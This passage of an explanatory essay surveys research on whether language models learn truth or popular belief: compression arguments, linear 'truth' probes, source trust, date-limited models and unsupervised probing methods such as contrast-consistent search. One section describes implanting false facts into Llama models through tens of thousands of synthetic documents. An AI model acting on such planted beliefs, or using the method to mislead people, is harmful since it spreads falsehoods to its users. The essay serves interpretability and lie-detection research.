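Nobody can check all the text an ordinary language model learns from, but researchers can write the training text themselves. They can then decide which statements are true, how common the false ones are and whether the errors follow a pattern, and examine what the model learns.

### Why truth might be cheaper to learn

One reason to expect training to favour truth comes from data compression. If logarithms are taken to base 2, the average of −log *p* that training lowers is also the number of bits per word that an ideal code based on the model's predictions would need to store the text. Better prediction is therefore better compression. The *minimum description length* principle counts the size of the model too, and prefers the explanation with the smallest total:

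length of the model + length of the data given the model.

Suppose a text contains 10,000 multiplication problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. The rule for multiplication might take 500 bits to write down, and it gives all 10,000 correct answers without any further storage. If each wrong answer is picked at random from 16 possibilities, storing it takes 4 bits, so the wrong answers take 40,000 bits in all. True reports can likewise be easier to compress than random errors, because one fact can explain many of them, while each error must be memorised separately. The Scientist AI proposal relies on a similar assumption that facts compress better.

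Now suppose that every wrong answer comes from adding 10 to the correct product. That false rule might take 510 bits to encode, and it generates all 10,000 wrong answers, so compression gives almost no reason to prefer the truth. A systematic falsehood could still take many more bits to encode if it conflicted with the rest of the text, because each conflict would need its own explanation. But the belief that humans have 48 chromosomes conflicted with very little that biologists had published by 1950.

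In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on text that gave one correct and one incorrect worked solution to each of 5,000 mathematical problems. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In the other, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

Researchers usually check whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer, but this can mislead. Suppose a model merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text, giving 50 percent to the correct answer and splitting the rest equally among 12 possible errors. The correct answer is then 12 times as likely as any single error, but no more likely than all the errors combined. Krestnikov therefore compared the probability of the correct solution with the total for all the errors his program could have produced,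 so 50 percent indicates no preference for the correct solution.

In models with 86 million parameters (adjustable internal values), the correct solution's share was 59.0 percent against random errors. Against a single false rule it was 48.8 percent, or 49.3 when the two solutions were equally long. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors, though part of the reason is that they gave some probability to errors that never occurred in the text. Krestnikov repeated the comparison with larger models on problems they had not seen:

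| Errors in the training text | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| One of ten offsets, chosen by a digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |

In the last row, a digit in the problem determines how far off the incorrect solution is, so a model can learn to predict the error. The correct solution's share fell below half, though it was still larger than the share of the one error that the rule produced. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false answers or had become less sure of the correct ones.

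When the false rule was more common than the truth, the models preferred it. With 60 percent of the solutions false, models with up to 86 million parameters preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. With 80 percent false, they preferred it in 90 percent. Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of the original and altered text preferred the original in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs.

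These results fit the compression argument, but they don't show that compression causes the preference. Krestnikov tested this by making the false rule longer, so that it stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models favoured whatever compresses best, the correct solution's share should have risen with the length of the rule, but at 86 million parameters it was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent. He withdrew his earlier claim that the preference grows with the length of the false description, and now treats compression only as a motivation for the experiments. The 55.6 percent is also an exception to the main result, since the models slightly preferred the truth to the false rule with one constant. That rule made only the first multiplication in each solution wrong, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation of why this would matter.

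### A bit that marks true statements

Probes can use the activations of many large models to separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way training on unlabelled text could produce this separation. Their explanation assumes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false statements.

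They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events mentioned. About 2 percent of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. However, the labels record whether an event happened according to the text, so an article that correctly reports that a strike was called off adds a "false" event. The figures may show only that denials cluster, which is weaker evidence that false assertions do.

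For their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every text consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An English equivalent would be "The capital of France: Paris. Churchill's nationality: British." Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability *ρ*, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise the program draws both at random from all the attributes, so France might get "Tuesday" and Churchill "copper".

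A model can predict the second attribute better if it notices whether the first one was correct. Suppose it has memorised all the correct attributes and there are a large number *A* of possible ones. If it ignores the first pair, its best strategy is to give the correct second attribute a probability of about *ρ* and to spread the remaining 1 − *ρ* evenly over the list. In bits, its loss is then

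- −log *ρ* if the text is true,
- −log(1 − *ρ*) + log *A* if the text is random.

If it first works out which kind of text it is reading, the loss falls to 0 for a true text and log *A* for a random one. The average saving is

−*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log(1 − *ρ*).

This is one bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The model can therefore lower its training loss by computing a "truth bit" from the first pair and using it to predict the second attribute, even though no text is labeled true or false.

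Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a model with a single layer can do this. The layer adds together vectors that represent the subject and the attribute. If the two belong together, parts of their vectors cancel, so the sum is shorter than it would be otherwise. The model then rescales every vector to a standard length, which magnifies whatever else a short vector contains, including the prediction of the second attribute. The model therefore predicts the correct attribute more confidently after a true first pair than after a false one. The rescaling also lets a simple probe separate true from false pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this construction, no such probe could do so without the rescaling.

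They then trained models with no parts held fixed on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99 percent of the texts true. The models memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps, and then predicted them with near certainty even after a false first pair. A probe could separate true from false texts only after about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, the models became less confident in predicting the correct attribute after a false one. The separation took longer to appear when 99.9 percent of the texts were true, and did not appear when all of them were.

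The same two stages occurred with English sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues took facts such as where people work, made false versions by substituting another answer of the same type, and joined the sentences in pairs, with both true or both false. They trained small models on one type of fact at a time. By the end of training, a probe could separate true from false sentences almost perfectly.

Llama-3-8B, a much larger model that Meta trained on ordinary text, behaved partly as the explanation predicts. On sentences about which languages people speak, it gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. A probe separated the true sentences from the false ones with over 95 percent accuracy in the middle and last layers. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the activations from false toward true, the model tended to give the correct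 answer a higher probability, even after misleading sentences. They do not claim that Llama computes its truth bit in the same way as the small models.

Such a bit could also mark what sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues tested this on OLMo3, an open model whose developers published versions saved at many points during training. They showed each version a few labeled claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked about surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and about common misconceptions. Some versions answered mostly by what was true, but some later ones went back to answering by what sounded true. Scores on standard tests stayed steady throughout. Whether a model separates truth from plausibility can therefore depend on when training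 stops.

### If most speakers share a wrong answer

Ravfogel and colleagues use artificial texts whose errors are random, so the correct attribute is also by far the most common one for its subject. They acknowledge that truth in their setting is the attribute that is frequent in the training data, and add that real false statements are not spread evenly over every possible answer.

Suppose the popular answer is wrong for one subject in five. Each text gives the popular answers to both of its questions with probability *ρ*, and random answers otherwise. The calculation of the saving is the same as before, with "popular" in place of "correct", so as in the popular-belief example, it doesn't depend on which answers are true. The model memorises the popular answers and learns a bit that marks whether a text agrees with them. A text from 1950 that says humans have 48 chromosomes, as was then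 believed, is marked "true", while one that gives the correct number, 46, is grouped with texts that give 31 or 112.

The text might also contain a consistent minority of experts. Say that 70 percent of texts give popular answers, 20 percent give correct ones and 10 percent give random ones. Take two questions on which the popular answer is wrong, so that the first answer shows which kind of text it is. A model that can make only one distinction between texts saves the following amounts when it predicts the second answer:

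| Distinction the model makes | Saving in bits |
|---|---|
| Popular answers or anything else | 0.88 |
| Correct answers or anything else | 0.72 |
| Random answers or anything else | 0.47 |

The most useful single bit marks whether an answer is popular. Distinguishing all three kinds of text saves 1.16 bits, so a large model would benefit from representing the experts' answers separately as well. A researcher might then find those answers in the model's activations, which makes this case more encouraging than the first. But, as with the readers of a rival textbook, if the 20 percent followed a rival theory that was also wrong, recognising them would save exactly as many bits.

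### Clusters of speakers

In real text, a reader can also use clues such as the author's name or style. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggested that models learn to recognise "personas", or clusters of speakers who tend to be truthful. Encyclopaedias and scientific journals, for example, share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model that had learned about such a cluster could predict what its members would say on a new subject.

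They tested this with arithmetic. Artificial speakers used invented operators, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, if the true meaning of op is addition and the false one is subtraction, 3 op 2 is 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one training text, two speakers used the true meaning of every operator at least 80 percent of the time, and two others used it at most 20 percent of the time. In a second text, each speaker was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful cluster.

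Joshi and colleagues trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model was about to give the true answer, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the text contained a truthful cluster. In a related experiment, some speakers used only three of the four operators in the training text. With a truthful cluster in the text, the model correctly predicted that a speaker who had been truthful about those three would be truthful about the fourth. Without one, it predicted that even the most truthful speaker would give the false answer, because the most similar speaker in the training text had been wrong about that operator.

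Evidence from a larger model supported the same conclusion. Joshi and colleagues further trained Alpaca, a chatbot based on an early Llama model, on truthful answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA. Its rate of truthful answers to the remaining questions rose from 39 to 74 percent, although the facts in the two sets were unrelated. Training on untruthful answers lowered the rate to 10 percent. This suggests that the training selected a general way of answering that the model had already learned.

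The label swap still applies to the arithmetic experiment. The program that wrote the text chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, so the model learned that there were two consistent groups, but only the researchers knew which to call truthful. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know whether the corresponding feature in large models is truth or some superficial property that correlates with it. They define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field agree on, so a 1950 textbook that gave the human chromosome count as 48 would qualify as truthful.

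Ravfogel and colleagues later trained models on four-part texts in which names and style gave no clue to truth. The only clue to whether the second statement was true was whether the first one was, and the models learned to use it. A model can therefore separate statements by whether they agree with what it has memorised, without recognising the kind of writer.

### Learning which source to trust

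Models may also learn more from sources that have been useful before. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage contained definitions of the aliases, along with questions and answers about the people behind them. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which acted as the name of its source. One source's definitions always matched the questions and answers, and the other's never did.

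In the second stage, both sources defined new aliases, with no questions or answers to check them against. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when the reliable source had defined them. The difference was small but persisted across 20 runs with different random strings. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. But when asked directly whom an alias referred to, the model did even better on definitions from a third source that was new to it than on those from the reliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result.

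This experiment suggests that training can produce something like source criticism, but the model judges a source by whether it agrees with the rest of the training data. If the questions and answers had repeated popular errors, the model would have learned to treat a source that also repeated them as more reliable than one that corrected them.

Later tests of already trained models have been less encouraging. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models answered questions using several conflicting sources in the prompt, and none consistently relied on the correct one. Llama models strongly favoured whichever source came first. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a "predictor's" answer and its stated accuracy. An answer with 25 percent accuracy is no better than a random guess, and one with 0 percent accuracy is always wrong,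 yet both models shifted substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases. These tests concern how models use sources in a prompt, which may differ from how they weigh sources in training.

### Implanting false facts

Researchers have also added falsehoods to models already trained on vast amounts of ordinary text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this mainly with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. For each falsehood, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true. Another model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook chapters. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

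The 24 false facts fell into four classes:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025;
- plausible but false events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
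- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square).

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model had done more than memorise a sentence by giving it tasks in which the false fact mattered but did not appear. One false fact was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Unless the implanted fact was egregiously false, models usually acted on it in practical tasks, and it also affected their more indirect reasoning.

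When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, the models' agreement with the implanted false facts fell only slightly. Most models also maintained these facts through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, a model cited the common advice of 350°F in its reasoning but still concluded that 450°F was best. Models that received the false facts only in their instructions often abandoned them when challenged in the same ways.

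Training was less effective at instilling the egregious falsehoods. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that researchers can't assume a model believes a claim just because they trained it on documents asserting it.

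Slocum and colleagues then fitted a probe to the activations to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge, and applied it to the implanted falsehoods and the correct facts they had replaced. The probe mostly classified the falsehoods as true and the correct facts as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods.

A second kind of probe detected implanted falsehoods more reliably. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, and fitted probes to separate the false ones from true statements. They tested each probe on a fact it had not been fitted to. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Fitting such a probe requires knowing which of the other implanted facts are false, which a learner that has only reports doesn't know. Detection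 also doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the false facts, because the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that wording.

This pattern would be expected if a falsehood is harder to learn when it conflicts with more of what the model has already learned. The law of gravity affects calculations throughout physics, whereas few other facts depend on a golfer's decision. But the earlier training text also states the correct law of gravity far more often than it reports the golfer's decision, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this repetition from the effect of the conflicts. In either case, the resistance came from the earlier text, so a false belief that fitted that text, as the belief that humans have 48 chromosomes once did, would meet little resistance.

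### Models trained only on old text

Old books contain systematic errors, so researchers don't have to invent them. Several groups have recently trained models from scratch on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which surveys such models, the Ranke-4B family has cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is a poor substitute because it does not reliably remove the model's later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

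Keeping modern knowledge out takes some care. The talkie team used conventional software to read scanned pages because modern AI systems can insert present-day facts into old text. Modern knowledge can also get in when a model is trained to answer questions using example answers from a modern chatbot. To avoid this, TypewriterLM, a model with a cutoff of 1913, was trained on example answers taken directly from historical documents (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

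They also tested whether the cutoff had worked, using descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Date-limited models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event. This shows that the date-limited models had learned little about later events, but it does not show how they handle the false beliefs of their own period.

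Another test, *Chronologic* (2026), measures how well models represent the past and rewards answers that match authentic text from the period, so a model would score well by repeating the period's mistakes. Modern models can also score well. On the knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2, while the version of talkie trained to follow instructions scored 22.6.

No published study appears to have tested a date-limited model on false claims that people accepted when its training text was written. Researchers could train a probe to separate claims that people accepted then and still accept from claims that they already rejected, and test it on claims that they accepted then but have since found false. If the probe grouped these false claims with the accepted ones, it would be tracking acceptance rather than truth. The most informative errors would be those that the old text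 already contained some evidence against, since no learner could be expected to correct the others. The human chromosome count may be one such error for a model with a cutoff of 1946, if its training text includes Painter's remark that his best cells showed only 46.

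## Searching a model's activations for truth without labels

Researchers fitted most of the probes in the previous section to statements already labelled true or false, and such labels can contain shared errors. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to fit a probe without labels. The method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

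### How contrast-consistent search works

The method starts with a list of yes/no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes each question twice, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". These two texts form a *contrast pair*, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. One is true and the other false, but neither is labeled. A language model processes both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the last token of each, *φ*(*x*⁺) and *φ*(*x*⁻).

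The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, *μ*⁺, from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts:

*φ̃*(*x*⁺) = *φ*(*x*⁺) − *μ*⁺ and *φ̃*(*x*⁻) = *φ*(*x*⁻) − *μ*⁻.

This step, called normalisation, removes whatever all the "Yes" texts have in common. It leaves information about truth in place, because some "Yes" texts are true and others are false.

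A probe then converts each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true:

*p*(*x*) = *σ*(*θ* · *φ̃*(*x*) + *b*).

Here *θ* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *θ* and *b* to make the sum of two terms as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

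- consistency: [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²
- confidence: min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the confidence term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0.

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
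| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After training, the probe's answer to a question is the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). If this average is above 0.5, the question goes into one group. Otherwise, it goes into the other.

The last two rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss doesn't resolve the label swap. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling of the two groups gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. Their evaluation therefore uses a little information from known answers, and no probe can score below 50 percent.

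They also suggest a way to tell which group contains the true statements without known answers. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the group it falls into must be the false one. The researcher has to know that the joining word means "and", because swapping "and" with "or" and true with false would restore the ambiguity. The test would work just as well for popular belief as for truth, because people who accept one statement and reject the other will reject the two together.

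### The argument for the method and its first results

Burns and colleagues argue that truth obeys rules of logic that few other features of a text obey. Changing an answer from "Yes" to "No" reverses whether it is true, but usually not whether the text is long, angry or about sport. A search for features that reverse in this way should therefore find few candidates besides truth.

Burns developed this argument in a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). He expects a model to benefit from keeping track of truth because true statements tend to occur together, an idea also behind Ravfogel and colleagues' truth bit. Useful features often correspond to a direction in activation space, which a simple probe can find. A very capable model might also represent what a human would say, which obeys the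 same rule of negation, but Burns expects few such alternatives and thinks researchers could tell them apart afterwards. He adds that the method had not been shown to separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, and guesses that models of the time might represent only what a human would say.

Burns and colleagues first tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. On the five models that had not already trained on most of these datasets, CCS answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly on average. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, and a probe fitted to labels gave 83.7 percent. CCS also depended less on how the researchers phrased the questions. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews did about as well on the other datasets as probes trained on those datasets, so it had not just learned a quirk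 of the reviews.

In another test, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers in front of the question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4 to 70.9 percent when they asked it directly, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, pointed out that the absurd answers had seriously misled only one of the six models, so the test gave little evidence of how robust CCS was on the others. Burns and colleagues also found that correct answers in front of the question had a similar effect, so the drop in accuracy may have come from the odd format and not from the model imitating falsehoods.

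### Every yes/no classification can have a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that dividing the questions by truth gives no lower a loss than dividing them any other way. Their first theorem is easy to check on four questions. Each column below divides them in a different way, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

| Question | True answer | Answer accepted in 1950 | Does the question begin with "Is"? |
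|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is Paris the capital of France? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do human cells have 48 chromosomes? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Choose any column and call its entry for a question *h*. Let the probe give the "Yes" text the probability *h* and the "No" text the probability 1 − *h*. For the chromosome question, the true answer has *h* = 0, so the terms are

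[0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and min{0, 1}² = 0.

The answer accepted in 1950 has *h* = 1, and the terms are

[1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and min{1, 0}² = 0.

Every entry in the table is a 0 or a 1, so these two calculations cover all of them. A column for four questions can be filled in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and each has a total loss of 0, the lowest possible. The probe's averaged answer is ½[*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*)] = *h*, so it reproduces whichever column we chose.

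The second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. By this theorem, for any probe and any classification of the questions, there is another probe with the same loss that produces that classification. The construction replaces both probabilities with 1 minus their values on each question where the original probe disagrees with the desired classification. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is 0.01 either way.

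The original confidence term, however, would change from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an unintended bias and correct it by taking the smallest of *p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻), 1 − *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). The corrected term is 0.01 before and after the change. They use the corrected term in both their proof of the theorem and their experiments.

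Both theorems show only that the rival probes exist. A linear probe can't compute every classification from a model's activations, and training finds some probes more easily than others. In practice, training may not produce probes for most of the 16 columns, or those probes may fail on new questions. So the theorems don't rule out CCS finding truth every time. But they do show that any such success must come from the model's activations and the training procedure, since the loss is equally low for the alternatives.

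### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To see which features CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added rival features to the questions. They used Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and two 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, one of them further trained to follow instructions. They fitted each probe 50 times from different random starting points.

They compared CCS with two standard methods that do not use the consistency rule. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences *φ̃*(*x*⁺) − *φ̃*(*x*⁻) vary most, then splits the questions by which side of zero they fall on along that direction. *k*-means sorts the differences into two clusters. Burns and colleagues had already found that PCA scored 70.1 percent in their main comparison, only about a point below CCS.

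In the first experiment, the model's input was a film review followed by "positive" or "negative", and the probes had to identify which was correct. All three methods did well with Chinchilla on unaltered IMDb reviews. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, which is chance. PCA and *k*-means sorted the pairs by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100 percent accuracy. Logistic regression, which fits a probe to labels, still worked well, so the activations did contain information about the reviews' sentiment.

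A *salient feature* is a property that stands out in a model's activations, whether or not it relates to truth. Here the added word was more salient than the sentiment of the review. But on DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries sorted by topic, PCA and *k*-means found the correct topic in Chinchilla's activations despite the added words. The added words also had less effect on the instruction-trained T5, though some of its CCS probes detected them.

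Opinions are more common in real datasets than random words like "banana". In the next experiment, the text introduced a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen verdict on the review, "positive" or "negative". All three methods accurately predicted Alice's verdict but not the sentiment of the review. The instruction-trained T5 showed the same pattern only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

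A third experiment, which used DBpedia, implied Alice's opinion without stating it. The model first read three examples in which Alice named the topic of a text. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The model then read a new text and a possible answer from Alice. Half of the new texts were about companies.

Farquhar and colleagues resolved the label swap using only the texts about other topics, so a probe that matched Alice would be right about those topics and wrong about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla did this, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and *k*-means mostly gave the correct topic even for companies. On the instruction-trained T5, all the methods did well with or without Alice's dislike of capitalism. So the implied opinion, though more realistic, had the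 weaker effect.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran two experiments without adding a rival feature. In one, they asked Chinchilla to judge answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The unsupervised methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal readings and careful research, whether or not it attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith. The difference was less consistent in the other models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected truth would not be affected by such instructions, and that there is no principled way to choose among the prompts. One could reply that careful instructions make the model work out the truth of statements that it would otherwise just read. Burns and colleagues say that CCS requires the model to actively evaluate the truth of its input.

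The other experiment compared the answers of CCS and PCA. If two methods were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this calculation predicts, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Some of this overlap may come from questions that are hard for any method. But the overlap and the methods' similar accuracy together suggest that most of CCS's success comes from using contrast pairs, and little from the consistency rule.

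### How can a banana look like an answer?

The banana result is puzzling at first because "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair. A probe that detected the word would give both texts a high probability, as in the row with two 0.9s, and its loss would be very high.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. They suppose that a model represents combinations of features as features in their own right, for which they cite some earlier evidence. One such feature might have these values:

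| End of the text | Value of the combined feature |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 |
| positive. Shed | −1 |
| negative. Shed | +1 |

The feature has opposite values on the two texts of each pair, as CCS requires. Which text gets the +1 depends only on the added word, so a probe that reads this feature sorts the pairs by whether that word is "banana" or "shed". Normalisation doesn't remove the feature, because its average over all the "positive" texts is already 0.

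The same reasoning applies to Alice's stated opinion, where the combined feature is +1 if her word matches the answer attached to the text and −1 otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect only whether the two words match, so the experiment doesn't show that the model represents what Alice believes. When her opinion is only implied, there is no such word to match, but a combination of "correct answer" and "about a company" would produce the same classification.

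The link with PCA also becomes clearer. Let *X* and *Y* be the values of a feature in the two texts of a pair. Normalisation makes their averages 0, so the variance of the difference is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*).

The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which makes the answers confident. The last term adds to the variance when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which makes the answers consistent. PCA selects the directions with the greatest variance, so these also tend to have a low CCS loss.

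### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues use this explanation to repair the method. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair and cluster the pairs by these averages. The added word appears in both texts, so it affects the clustering, but truth should not, because a feature with opposite values in the two texts cancels out in the average. They then normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster.

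In the banana cluster, every "positive" text has +1 on the combined feature, so subtracting their average leaves 0. The same happens to the "negative" texts, and to both kinds in the shed cluster. The subtraction doesn't remove the truth feature, because each cluster contains both good and bad reviews.

Here are their results on film reviews for Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, in percent:

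| Added to the review | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy for CCS in both cases, but hardly helped PCA with Alice. The replication also weakens some of the earlier findings. When Alice gave her opinion, most of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral classified the reviews no better than chance, but only a few of them predicted her opinion. Probes on other models predicted it more often, though the effect was weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In a follow-up to the DBpedia experiment, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result on any of three models, and CCS did well with and without clustering. However, in stress tests for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two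 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that methods without labels still tend to find the most salient feature.

Clustering did not make CCS less sensitive to the prompt. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS scored 66 percent with a plain prompt and 76 percent with the Professor Smith prompt. With clustering, it scored 65 and 76 percent. A probe trained with labels scored 81 percent with both prompts. The claims' truth could therefore be recovered equally well with a simple probe under either prompt, which counts against the reply that Mistral evaluates the claims only when the prompt asks for care. The instructions seem to have made truth more salient without making more information about it available.

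Clustering can't remove popular belief either. In 1950 people accepted "Do human cells have 48 chromosomes? Yes" and rejected the same question with "No". A feature that tracks acceptance would have opposite values in the two texts and cancel out in their average, so normalisation wouldn't remove it, just as it doesn't remove truth. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge the model simulates on behalf of someone else.

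### Negation and popular belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that CCS could fail even without an added distraction. Their contrast pairs were simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On a version of Meta's LLaMA with 33 billion parameters, their probes reached losses between 0.003 and 0.013 but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time.

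In two of the three layers Levinstein and Herrmann examined, the probes had learned to recognise negation instead of truth. In the last layer, the probes gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with it 0.04, although only about half of each kind were true. Normalisation was meant to prevent this, but it only removes the difference between the two groups' averages, and the probes behind these figures were small neural networks, which can also use other differences. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results from the other designs they tried.

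They also argue that logical consistency could never be enough to isolate truth. A probe might classify statements by whether they are "true and commonly believed". For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

Pr(*x* and *P*(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*(*x*)) = 1,

so the probabilities add up just as they do for truth.

CCS applies one probe to a statement and to its negation. The equation is correct, but it does not describe this check. In 1950, the statement that humans have 46 chromosomes was true but not commonly believed, and its negation was false. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would give both a probability of 0, so the consistency term would be 1, its maximum. CCS therefore penalises such a probe whenever a true statement is not commonly believed.

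Levinstein and Herrmann's other example, "believed by most people", passes this test. Most biologists in 1950 rejected the statement that humans have 46 chromosomes and accepted its negation, so the two statements get probabilities of 0 and 1, and the loss is 0. The rule of negation excludes some mixtures of truth and opinion, but it can't exclude a consistent opinion.

### Twenty directions or one feature?

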